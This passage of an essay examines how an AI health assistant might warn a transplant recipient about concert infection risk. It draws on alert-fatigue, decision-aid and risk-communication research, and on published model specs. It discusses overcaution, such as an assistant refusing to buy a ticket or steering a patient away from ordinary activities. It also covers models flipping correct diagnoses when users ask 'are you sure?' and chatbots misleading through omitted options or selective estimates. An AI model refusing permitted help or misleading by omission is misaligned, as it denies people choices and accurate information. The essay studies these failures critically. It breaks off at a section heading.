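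Much of the other standard advice, such as consulting users and fitting alerts into the working day, rests on interviews and expert judgement. This advice is often plausible. For example, a participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and getting an alert about something else. But Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018) concluded in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* that it remained uncertain which factors make decision support more effective.

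### Following wrong advice

People can also trust a system too much and accept its advice even when other information contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

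Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers wrote the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

Experiments with untrained people support the same conclusion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with an AI system giving them mistaken assessments. They were less accurate if they saw the AI's assessment before making their own. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people doing a simulated medical task with images followed noticeably wrong AI advice, then repeated the same errors without the AI. If an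 assistant wrongly told the transplant recipient that all ham was dangerous, she might go on refusing hot ham toasties for years.

More explanation does not always help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that explanations could increase clinicians' trust in incorrect recommendations as well as correct ones. It also found that less expert clinicians may gain more from AI support, so people who are easily misled may also benefit most from good advice.

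### What carries over to someone without training

None of these studies tested an assistant that repeatedly warns the same patient, so applying them to the concertgoer is an inference. Some evidence on tools for patients is encouraging. Tsang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.79 for tests and other non-drug safety measures when a system included something for patients, such as text reminders, and 1.37 when it didn't. For medicines, the patient component made no difference. Most of the systems also had features for clinicians, so we can't tell from these trials how patients would respond to a warning if no doctor were involved.

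Unlike a doctor, she has asked for the advice, so a warning is less of an interruption, and she won't receive thousands a year. But when software warns too often, doctors compensate by overriding it, and they have the training to do this well at least some of the time. She lacks that training, and no pharmacist will check her decision. The assistant therefore has to filter out unimportant warnings before she sees them.

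She could also follow bad advice or fail to use good advice. The mammogram experiment suggests the first may happen, and participants in the Oxford chatbot trial often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. An easy precaution is for the assistant to ask what she already plans to do, or what her transplant team has told her, before it gives a recommendation. The Spanish experiment suggests that this might make her less likely to accept the assistant's mistakes, and her reply might contain a fact that the assistant lacks.

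Repeated "see your doctor" notices probably lose their effect, as repeated alerts do. If a person would act on a single recommendation 40% of the time, and each additional one in the same answer cut that by 30%, as each additional alert did for the New York clinicians, she would act on a given recommendation 28% of the time when there were two and about 20% of the time when there were three.

| Recommendations in the answer | Chance she acts on each | Average number she acts on |
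|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.55 |

Giving her three recommendations instead of one raises the number she acts on but halves the chance that she acts on the most important one. If calling about a fever could save her life and the other two recommendations are routine, the longer answer is worse. A company that measured only how many recommendations users followed might conclude that the longer answer is better.

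The assistant also shouldn't drop every notice, because leaving out essential advice can do severe harm. It should keep notices that give a reason, a person or team to contact, and a time, such as "Call your transplant team the same day if you get a fever." It could also offer to draft a message to the team or find their number. In the trials of doctors, systems did better when doctors could act directly from the alert, and the same may be true for patients.

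If the assistant mentioned her transplant in every answer, she would probably learn to skip over it. Suppose she asks 200 questions over a winter, from recipes to train times, and the transplant changes ten of the answers. The other 190 mentions would be of no use to her. The assistant would do better to check every question against her transplant and medicines but mention them only when they change the advice or when it needs to confirm that its information is current. For example, it would mention the transplant when she asks about a cold ham sandwich but not when she asks for a soup recipe.

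This approach creates a different risk, because she may come to treat silence as a sign of safety. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government, lists overdependence on alerts among the unintended consequences of these systems. If a new drug is missing from the assistant's record, the assistant won't warn her about interactions with it, and she may assume it has checked. The assistant should tell her at the start which conditions and medicines it checks, and ask her to report any change in treatment. If she asks about a drug or food that it can't check properly, it should say so.

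## Explaining risk and sharing the decision

Even if the concertgoer notices a warning, she still has to choose between going in a mask and staying at home. Both are reasonable, and the better option depends on how much she would mind missing the concert, which the assistant can't look up. In medicine, choices like this are made through shared decision-making, in which a professional explains the evidence, the patient says what matters to her, and they decide together.

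### The three-talk model

Elwyn, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *A three-talk model for shared decision making*, break the conversation into three parts:

- In team talk, the clinician explains that there is a choice to make, offers support and asks about the patient's goals.
- In option talk, they compare the alternatives and discuss the harms and benefits of each.
- In decision talk, the clinician asks what matters most to the patient, and they settle on a plan that fits her informed preferences.

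The conversation can move back and forth between the parts. The 2012 version of the model began with "choice talk". The revised version emphasizes support more, because some patients become anxious when they hear there are alternatives and fear the doctor will leave them to decide alone. Patients may also want to know the options without taking full responsibility for the decision. If the concertgoer asks "What would you do?", an assistant that only repeats the options isn't sharing the decision with her.

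The evidence behind the model is mostly professional opinion. Of 316 doctors who reviewed it, 59% thought it could be helpful in practice. In a wider survey, only seven of the 153 people who answered every question described themselves as patients. The model is a sensible way to organise a conversation, but this research didn't test whether it leads to better decisions.

Not every health question needs this much deliberation. *The Meaning of Screening*, a 2026 paper on prenatal testing, describes tools for shared decisions as particularly useful when there is no "correct" medical option. The concert question includes choices with and without a correct option. Calling her transplant team about a fever is clearly better than waiting, and wearing a mask is nearly as clear a choice. But whether to go in a mask or stay at home depends on her values.

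An assistant would be wrong to present calling about a fever as one option among several, because that hides how strong the case for calling is. It would also be wrong to tell her that she must stay at home, since that presents its own view of what a concert is worth as a medical fact.

### What decision aids achieve

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a choice, gives evidence about each option and helps people work out what they care about. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published its latest review of these tools in January 2024. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions.

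| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher on a 100-point scale | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 |
| Informed choice that matched the person's values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% fewer people | 21 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |

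If 40 people in 100 would make an informed choice that matched their values without a decision aid, about 70 would do so with one. The reviewers had only moderate confidence in that result, but high confidence in the others. Consultations were 1.5 minutes longer when patients and clinicians used the aid together.

These are good results for simple tools, but the decisions studied were bigger than whether to go out for an evening. The most common were about heart treatments, cancer screening, cancer treatment, mental health and joint replacement. People usually face such decisions once or twice, with a clinician involved, while the concertgoer will have to decide again every time someone invites her out.

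Individual decision aids can also fail to show a benefit when tested. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer* reports that more than 26,000 patients have used a German website about treatment for the disease, but a large randomised trial found no effect four weeks later. The same paper reports that users' uncertainty about their decision fell from 37.5 to 20.1 points out of 100 between starting and finishing the aid. That comparison had no control group, and only 39% of users supplied complete data. The drop may have been real but short-lived, or similar patients may have become just as sure without the website.

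### What personal risk estimates add

Most decision aids give everyone the same figures. According to *Knowledge translation of research findings*, personalised risk communication can range from a list of someone's risk factors to a calculated absolute risk. The main review of whether personalising helps is Cochrane's *Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests*, which includes 41 trials and 28,700 participants. Among people who received personal risk information, 45.2% made an informed choice about screening, compared with 20.2% of those who received general information.

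That large difference comes from only three trials, and their results varied a good deal. More than half of the people with personal estimates still didn't make an informed choice. Personal estimates also seemed to make people slightly more likely to have the test (odds ratio 1.15), but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the extra tests came from informed choices. Anxiety did not rise significantly.

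The searches ended in March 2012, and most of the evidence concerns screening for breast and bowel cancer. The reviewers warn against applying it even to other kinds of screening. The review therefore offers indirect support for an assistant giving the transplant recipient her own estimate, but it doesn't show which way of presenting the estimate works best.

### Presenting the numbers

An assistant could tell the concertgoer that she has ten times the average person's risk, but she would then have to guess the average. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people make such guesses, using a 2019 story from the BBC News website. In one version, eating mushrooms lowered the chance of mild cognitive impairment by 50%. In the other, 9 in 100 people who ate a lot of mushrooms had the condition, compared with 19 in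 100 who ate few.

The researchers analysed answers from 1,093 readers. Those who had seen only the 50% figure had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9, were close to the true values, but individual guesses were often far off, with a median error of 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Readers who had seen the absolute figures had a median error of zero. They only had to remember the numbers, so the test was easier for them, but sparing people the guesswork is the reason for giving absolute risks. Readers found the two versions equally interesting and easy to understand. About 80% had a degree, so a less educated group might make larger errors.

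Relative figures can also change decisions. Farmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, but only 15% when they read its absolute benefit. Only 28% of people given a starting risk and a relative change could work out the absolute benefit, so the assistant should do the multiplication itself.

An AI assistant should also use the same denominator for every risk it compares. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review, describes "denominator neglect", the tendency to look at the first number in a ratio and ignore the second. The concertgoer's risk this week is 4 in 10,000 and the average attendee's is 4 in 100,000. Someone who ignored the denominators would think the two risks were equal. They are much harder to confuse if the concertgoer's risk is given as 40 in 100,000.

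Counts of people or events also make conditional probabilities easier to follow. The same review reports that doctors who often misjudged what a test result meant did dramatically better when they saw the information as natural frequencies, which are counts from a single imagined group. The calculation of this week's chance of a surge shows why:

- Out of 40 winter weeks, 10 are surge weeks and 30 are normal.
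- The warning signal appears in 9 of the surge weeks and 3 of the normal ones.
- The signal therefore appears in 12 weeks, and 9 of those are surges.

That gives 75%, the same answer as Bayes' theorem, and most people can check it in their heads.

Comparing a person's risk with the average helps because people are poor judges of how their risk compares with others'. *Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that patients often regarded a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, and that women whose illnesses raised their risk often misjudged how they compared with others. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of Personalized Breast Cancer Screening (DECIDO Study)*, each woman received one chart of her own five-year risk of breast cancer and another for an average woman of her age. The women valued understanding their risk, but their knowledge of the benefits and harms of screening remained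 low despite a detailed leaflet. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the charts helped.

Charts like these often show 100 small figures, some coloured in. They suit a risk of several per cent but not the transplant recipient's risk from the concert, which would fill less than a twentieth of one figure.

Replacing the numbers with words is worse. *Words or numbers* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and found that people overestimated the risk of side effects when they read common verbal descriptions instead of numbers. A language model adds its own errors when it chooses the words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* found that models still chose words poorly when given the correct summary statistics, so better arithmetic alone wouldn't fix the problem. It also cites work in which models were less likely to explain a probability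 if the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A frightened transplant patient might therefore be less likely to get a number than a calm one.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Her risk could be anywhere from 20 to 80 in 100,000, because the effect of a transplant is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* found in five experiments that people noticed the uncertainty when they saw a numerical range, but their trust in the number and its source fell little. This may reassure a company worried that a range this wide will make its assistant look incompetent. Trust fell more when the uncertainty was stated explicitly in words. Readers didn't take words such as "about" and "estimated" as a sign of uncertainty at all, so "about 40" alone would probably not convey that the true figure might be 80.

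Other experiments are less reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. In another, most participants thought a source that gave a range was more honest, but a small group thought it was less honest.

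False certainty can backfire when people later see conflicting information. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Half saw a confident version and half saw one that included uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Those who had seen the confident version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to be vaccinated fell further, by about a third of a standard deviation.

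An assistant that reads weekly virus data will have to revise its estimates often, so this last experiment is probably the closest to its situation. If the assistant gives her a range on Monday and a lower figure on Friday, the change will look like an ordinary update. Telling her that such revisions are normal may also help. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that such messages can offset a loss of credibility, but notes that researchers still need to test the effect properly.

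Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about the AI itself in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a fuller explanation of the risks of using language models. The fuller explanations lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, and health-specific ones lowered it further. Overall, people became no more confident about when to rely on a model, though those who knew more about AI gained confidence and those who disliked effortful thinking lost it.

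The participants watched scripted conversations and reported their attitudes, so the study doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions. Still, the result suggests that a general warning does little to help people decide which answers to trust. An assistant could instead name the part of its answer most likely to be wrong and explain how to check it.

### A model answer

Suppose the assistant has already confirmed the concertgoer's transplant and medicines. It could reply:

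> "Out of 100,000 kidney transplant recipients who went to a concert like this one this week without a mask, I'd expect about 40 to end up in intensive care or die from an infection they caught there. It could be anywhere from 20 to 80, because estimates of how much a transplant raises the risk vary between studies. For 100,000 average concertgoers, it would be about 4. A close-fitting mask would cut your risk to about 20 in 100,000, and staying at home would remove it. If you go, I'd wear the mask. Whether to go is more personal. How much would you mind missing this one? Whatever you decide, a fever would be a reason to call your transplant team the same day."

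| Part of the answer | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in 100,000, not "ten times the risk" | Farmer and colleagues: people misjudge absolute risks when they have only relative ones | Mostly well-educated readers of one news story |
| The average person's risk, with the same denominator | *Beyond Fracture Probability*: people neglect denominators and misjudge how they compare with others | Little direct evidence that the comparison improves choices |
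| A range of 20 to 80, with a reason | *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* and Batteux and colleagues: a numerical range costs little trust, and false certainty costs more later | No test of personal advice from an assistant |
| The risk for each option | *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*: comparing options improves knowledge and accurate risk perception | Trials of much larger decisions |
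| A recommendation to wear the mask | Elwyn and colleagues: patients may not want the whole responsibility | An argument, not a trial result |
| One question about what matters to her | *The Meaning of Screening*: aids match choices to values better when they help people clarify those values; Sayres and colleagues: people welcome relevant questions | Neither tested a single question |
| The fever advice | Tests of medical AI in which omissions caused most of the severe errors | Scoring that probably exaggerated omissions |

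The answer leaves out the antiviral plan, which she needs before Saturday only if she decides to go. The assistant can raise it in its next reply, when it won't distract her from the decision. The fever advice has to be in the first answer, in case she closes the app without replying.

The assistant should be willing to change its recommendation based on her reply, since otherwise there is no reason to ask. If she writes that she has wanted to see this singer live since she was at school, the assistant should help her go safely. If she is going only because a friend had a spare ticket, staying at home may be better.

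### Language models as decision aids

Recent studies suggest that language models seldom give an answer like this unprompted. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), 300 people asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat about breast or prostate cancer screening. Blinded raters scored the answers against standards for health information, such as giving benefits and harms in numbers. Without help, people got answers that scored only 17% of the maximum on one scale and 13% on the other.

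A short reminder to ask about the possible consequences of each option moderately improved the answers. Even when the researchers wrote well-informed prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half the maximum. The low scores partly reflect the task, because participants asked about screening in general and the scales rewarded details about particular tests. Newer models may do better. But the typical prompt was only seven words long, and an assistant that gives balanced numbers only when users know to ask will fail most users.

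Models can also mention a patient's values without using them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) gave four models two patient cases, one about cancer and one about the heart. Each case included either no stated preference or one of 12, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models rated their own recommendations on a five-point scale of aggressiveness.

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. (The paper describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but its scores work out to 13% to 27%.) Depending on the model, the rating moved in the direction the patient wanted in 62.5% to 100% of cases where the researchers had predicted a direction. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated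 theirs 2. A patient who said nothing about her values might therefore get bolder or more cautious advice depending on which company's assistant she used.

Basu presents this as a pilot, and it ran each case only once. A small shift can also be correct, because a patient with chest discomfort may need urgent tests whatever he prefers. A model that always followed preferences would be dangerous. The experiment would be more informative if it separated choices that depend on values from those with a clearly better option. Having the model score every option against the patient's values seemed to help a little, but having it list those values first did not.

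*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) presents an aid for choosing treatments for childhood arthritis. Three specialists judged its output on ten cases and rated 97% of outputs acceptable for safety and for acknowledging patients' preferences, but only 70% for the suitability of the treatment and 60% for factual consistency. The aid's recommendation matched each specialist's in one case out of ten. The specialists agreed with one another no more often, so the comparison can't show who was right.

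The 34 people who gave a patient's view mostly saw the aid as a way to prepare for an appointment. Just over half (52%) answered "maybe" when asked whether it would help them choose a medicine. Several valued its questionnaire because it made them think about what they wanted before they saw the doctor.

The largest study of this kind of preparation supports them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, a Google study by Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), compared an ordinary chatbot with a structured one that asked about the user's situation, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the clinician and wrote a summary. Both used the same language model. In surveys after the conversation, 73.8% of people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary one.

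The study included 802 adults, but the survey covers only 460 of their 866 conversations, and only 79 of those 460 were with the ordinary chatbot. Clinicians also judged the structured conversations more complete, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the users' own, so how prepared users feel is evidently a poor guide to the quality of their preparation.

A small trial of a chatbot for genetic testing suggests the same. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, people who used the chatbot scored 33 out of 100 for uncertainty about their decision, compared with 53 in the comparison group. They also reported less regret, but their knowledge barely improved. The trial was too small to be conclusive, but a company that measured only how confident its users felt could wrongly conclude that they understood the information.

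### When the user is alone

A doctor who discusses the concert with the transplant recipient can examine her, look up her blood results and notice if she has misunderstood. He will also be responsible for her care if she falls ill the following week. A general-purpose assistant usually offers none of this. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 sources and identifies several dangers of using AI in these decisions. Fluent language can make an answer seem more authoritative than it is, a system may guess a patient's preferences instead of asking, and it may report uncertainty without arranging any follow-up. The framework is largely one researcher's synthesis, and nobody has yet tested it with patients.

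These problems are worse without a clinician, because the user has little means of checking the answer. Asking the assistant whether it is sure may backfire. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten language models in which that question, with no new medical information, led the models to change more right diagnoses to wrong ones than the reverse. An answer can also mislead the user without containing errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* notes that a chatbot can steer someone by leaving out a relevant option, and a user who has never heard of that option won't notice that it is missing.

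An assistant can replace some of what she loses. It can offer to check the new virus figures on Friday and tell her whether they change the estimate, and it can ask her early the next week whether she has any symptoms. It shouldn't promise to "look after" her unless it will send those messages, because she might wait for a message instead of calling her team.

Worrying symptoms, and decisions that need a test or a prescription, call for a clinician. Some other conversations should also move to one, even if the assistant could produce an answer:

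- Her transplant team has told her something different. The team may have a reason that isn't in her records, so the assistant should help her ask about it, not argue the case itself.
- She is too frightened to weigh the options, or someone is pressing her to choose one of them.
- She wants someone to share the responsibility for a serious decision. An assistant can recommend a mask, but it can't share responsibility for stopping a transplant drug.

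A good handover means she doesn't have to start again. The assistant could draft a message for her to send, using the structure that Tan and colleagues tested: "I had a kidney transplant two years ago and take tacrolimus, mycophenolate and prednisolone. I'm thinking of going to an indoor concert on Saturday in a close-fitting mask. Do my latest blood results suggest I should stay at home? If I catch COVID-19, which antiviral should I take, and who would adjust my tacrolimus?"

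The assistant's advice will still influence the care people receive. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, that randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of patients who were offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the offer reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

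Those patients were also less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although doctors thought they described their symptoms more clearly. The researchers attribute the chatbot's slant to developers' fear of liability, though ordinary medical caution about antibiotics could explain part of it. They found no sign of worse health in the short term. But doctors can't correct for a slant they don't know about, so the concertgoer's message should include the assistant's estimate and the reasons for its advice. Her team can then tell her if either is wrong.

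## Protecting users without overriding their choices

The concertgoer may read the assistant's estimate, understand it, and still decide to go without a mask. She may also ask the assistant to stop mentioning her transplant. In both cases, the assistant might protect her better from viruses by acting against her wishes. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for her own good, and philosophers have argued since at least the 19th century about when it is justified.

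### Soft, hard and epistemic paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. One of his examples is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and the man is an adult who is thinking clearly, the officer should warn him and let him cross.

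In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which means interfering only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary. He rejected hard paternalism, which means overriding an informed, voluntary choice for the person's own good. He also thought that a choice can be more or less voluntary, and that it should be more clearly voluntary when the danger is greater or harder to reverse. An assistant could therefore accept a quick "yes, I know" from someone who plans to go to a concert, but not from someone who plans to stop taking a transplant drug.

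Epistemic paternalism means withholding or shaping information for someone's good. Doctors once did this routinely. In a 1961 survey, 90% of the American doctors who responded preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey in 1977, 97% preferred to tell them.

An assistant could do all three in the concert case:

- **Soft:** It tells the woman that her risk of severe illness without a mask is about 40 in 100,000, and checks that she has understood.
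- **Hard:** Suppose she has no ticket yet and asks the assistant to buy one. It refuses, although she understands the risk.
- **Epistemic:** It tells her that her risk could be 80 in 100,000 and leaves out that it could also be 20.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that even a refusal to help can be paternalistic if the helper substitutes his own judgement for the other person's on a matter that is hers to decide. On this view, refusing to buy the ticket could be paternalistic even though she can buy one elsewhere. A refusal also matters more to someone who relies on an assistant for her shopping because she can't easily use a website.

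Leaving out the lower estimate could affect her more than the refusal would, because she could at least object to a refusal. At a risk of 40 in 100,000, going in a mask is the better choice for her. At 80 in 100,000, staying home would gain her about 18 hours of healthy life, more than the 12 she feels she would lose by missing the concert. If she heard only the higher figure, she would miss the concert and believe she had made the choice herself.

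### The case for stronger protection

One reason to protect users more strongly is that an assistant can draw on far more medical research than they can, and they can do little to check its answers. Explaining the evidence doesn't fully solve this problem. In the Cochrane review of personal risk estimates, more than half of the people given an estimate still didn't make an informed choice.

Users may also be under pressure, which Feinberg thought could make a choice less voluntary. A friend may have paid for the concertgoer's ticket, for example, or a website may be counting down the minutes until it releases her seat.

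Illness and treatment can impair judgement too. In a 1972 study of hospital patients taking prednisone, 1.3% of those on up to 40 mg a day had psychiatric reactions, as did 18.4% of those on more than 80 mg. The concertgoer's low dose is unlikely to affect her thinking. But if her body started to reject the kidney, she might receive steroid infusions of far more than 80 mg, just when an infection would be most dangerous.

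Scale is another argument for protection. An assistant's careless default can harm people in every country where it is available, whereas a doctor's careless habit harms only his own patients. The company also has to choose a default, because the assistant has to mention one option first. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have defended defaults that steer people towards a better option but leave the others open. Mentioning the mask first is a default of this kind.

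### The case for autonomy

The user gives up the evening, and she knows what it is worth to her. This matters even more across many users. In the fictional season, highly vulnerable people attended concerts 10,000 times, with an average risk of severe illness of 2 in 10,000. If they all wore masks, about one would become severely ill. If assistants somehow kept them all at home, nobody would, but they would miss 10,000 evenings.

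If these people fear severe illness as much as the concertgoer does, staying at home is better only for those who would lose less than about 4.4 healthy hours by missing the concert. With accurate information, they could choose to stay at home and the others could go, whereas a blanket refusal would make the others worse off. This argument assumes that people understand the information and act on it. Where many don't, a clearer explanation is usually better than a refusal, because a refusal also stops the people who did understand.

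Someone who has lived with a condition for years may know things that her assistant doesn't. A concertgoer, for example, knows how she feels after three hours in a mask and whether anyone at her clinic answers the phone on a Saturday. Her experience is a poorer guide to rare dangers. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 an evening, she would have about a 99% chance of getting through 100 evenings without severe illness. If the risk were ten times higher, she would still have about a 90% chance. Going to 100 concerts without severe illness is therefore only weak evidence that concerts are safe for her. An assistant should generally trust her about the burden of a precaution but keep its own estimate of how likely a rare harm is.

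### The dignity of risk

Disability scholars have studied what happens when people are too cautious on someone else's behalf. In a 1972 article about people with intellectual disabilities, the American writer Robert Perske used the phrase "the dignity of risk." He argued that carers who removed every danger also denied people a normal life, and that taking ordinary risks was part of being treated as a human being.

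Perske was defending people whose ability to choose was often in doubt. Nobody has reason to doubt the concertgoer's ability, so his argument applies even more strongly to her. But a care provider could use the phrase to excuse neglect. An assistant that sent her into a crowded hall without mentioning masks would not respect her dignity, because she can't choose to take a risk she doesn't know about.

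Unrequested caution can also come from a stereotype. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues reported in 2021 that 82.4% of the 714 American doctors they surveyed thought people with a significant disability had a worse quality of life than other people. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of the people with moderate to serious disabilities they interviewed rated their own quality of life as good or excellent. A good life can still be worse than average, but these results suggest that outsiders may underestimate how much a disabled or ill person enjoys her life. An assistant that made this mistake would recommend staying at home too often, because it would underestimate what she loses by doing so.

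The psychologist Beatrice Wright used the term "spread" for a related error, in which people let one impairment colour their view of the whole person. An assistant would make this error if it suggested a less demanding job to the concertgoer because she has a transplant. Before adding a caution, it should be able to explain how her condition makes the harm it warns about more likely or more severe. It can do so for a crowded hall in January, because her drugs weaken her defences against viruses, but it has no such reason to steer her away from a promotion.

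### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describe how each company wants its models to behave. The *Model Spec* is mostly a set of rules with worked examples, and each rule has a rank that determines who can override it. *Claude's Constitution* relies more on broad principles. Anthropic wants its models to use judgement in unfamiliar situations, but keeps fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour.

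OpenAI has revised its document since that October 2025 edition. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added principles for teenagers in December 2025. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. Neither announcement mentions a change to the rules on adults' autonomy or medical advice.

OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on autonomy, and under either company's approach an assistant should buy the ticket. If a request seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, OpenAI wants the model to note the concern briefly, then respect her decision once she understands it. This is very close to Feinberg's soft paternalism. Anthropic wants Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing but generally to favour their autonomy when they want help with something legal that endangers only themselves.

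Both companies also reject leaving out the lower estimate. OpenAI considers it a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and Anthropic rules out creating false impressions through selective framing. However, OpenAI lets developers override its rule against lying with an explicit instruction, so the developer of a transplant app built on OpenAI's models could tell it to give only the worst case, although OpenAI warns that misleading people may break its usage policies.

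The companies differ more on health advice. OpenAI wants models to give people medical information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals where they are better placed to give it. Anthropic wants frank advice that fits the person's situation, without defensive caution. Both approaches seem to allow recommending a mask, since that doesn't require a medical licence. The answers might differ if the concertgoer asked, "What would you do?" In OpenAI's example of a user asking whether to leave a partner, the approved answer begins by telling her that only she can decide.

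It is less clear when an assistant should bring up a health condition that the user hasn't mentioned. Three of OpenAI's examples point in different directions:

- A user asks for a resignation letter. The model should first remind him that he is saving for a home and needs a stable income.
- A user asks about the weather. The model should not add a personal remark about her style.
- A user on a video call walks away from a lit stove. The model should stay silent until it sees dark smoke.

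A transplant recipient who asks for a concert ticket falls somewhere between these cases, because the danger isn't imminent but is more serious than a missed house deposit. Neither company specifies how high the risk must be before a model should mention a user's condition, how often it may do so, or how to tell whether the user has understood. The action threshold could fill the first gap by having the assistant mention the condition when it could reasonably change the user's choice. These documents also describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its document.

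OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes more protective principles for users aged 13 to 17, based on their different developmental needs. Treating adults with serious illnesses the same way would be a mistake. The concertgoer's transplant affects her immune system but not her ability to decide. The assistant should, however, encourage a 15-year-old with a transplant to involve his parents.

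### When a user doesn't want her condition mentioned

The concertgoer might tell her assistant, "Stop bringing up my transplant." She may share her screen with colleagues, or she may be tired of being a patient. She already knows about her transplant, so a reminder adds nothing unless it comes with a fact she may not know.

An assistant can often use what it knows about a user's health risk without mentioning it. If she asks for a picnic recipe, it can choose one without unpasteurised cheese. But it should get her permission to tailor its answers this way, because otherwise she wouldn't know it was leaving out some options. It could ask, "Shall I keep taking your health risk into account without mentioning it, or ignore it?"

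The concertgoer's request carries less weight when the assistant has new and serious information, such as that an antibiotic she has just mentioned can raise her tacrolimus to toxic levels. Mill considered a similar problem with poisons and thought the law could require a warning label, because no buyer could want to be unaware that a substance is poisonous. The concertgoer was probably trying to stop repeated reminders, and would want to hear about the antibiotic.

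The assistant could settle this in advance by asking whether she wants an exception for urgent dangers. If she refuses, OpenAI's ranking of rules may still provide an answer, since it lets users override the default against withholding information but not the rule that a model should try to prevent imminent physical harm. The assistant would then not comment on the concert, but would still warn her if she was about to take a dangerous antibiotic. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but she might reasonably object that the assistant had broken its word, so it should tell her about the exception when she makes the request.

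### She has heard the risk and declines the mask

Suppose the concertgoer replies, "I understand, but I'm not wearing a mask. I want to sing." She could refuse without being irrational, either because she would find the mask worse than losing nine hours of healthy life or because she fears illness less than the earlier calculation assumed.

The assistant could offer one easier alternative, such as wearing the mask in the queue and the crowded foyer and taking it off for the singing. If she declines that too, the assistant should drop the subject and help her with the train times as fully as it would help anyone else. It should still give her the advice about fever if it hasn't already, because doing so doesn't reopen her decision about the mask.

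The assistant can respect her choice without agreeing that it is safe. If she later asks, "So I'll be fine?", it should say that she probably will be and repeat the figure of 40 in 100,000. It should bring up the mask again only if something important changes, such as treatment for rejection. For next month's concert, it could just ask whether she wants to do the same as last time.

Alert fatigue is a practical reason not to keep repeating a warning. But the assistant should stop even if a fifth warning would persuade the user, because by then it would be wearing her down instead of informing her.

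### She seems to misunderstand the risk

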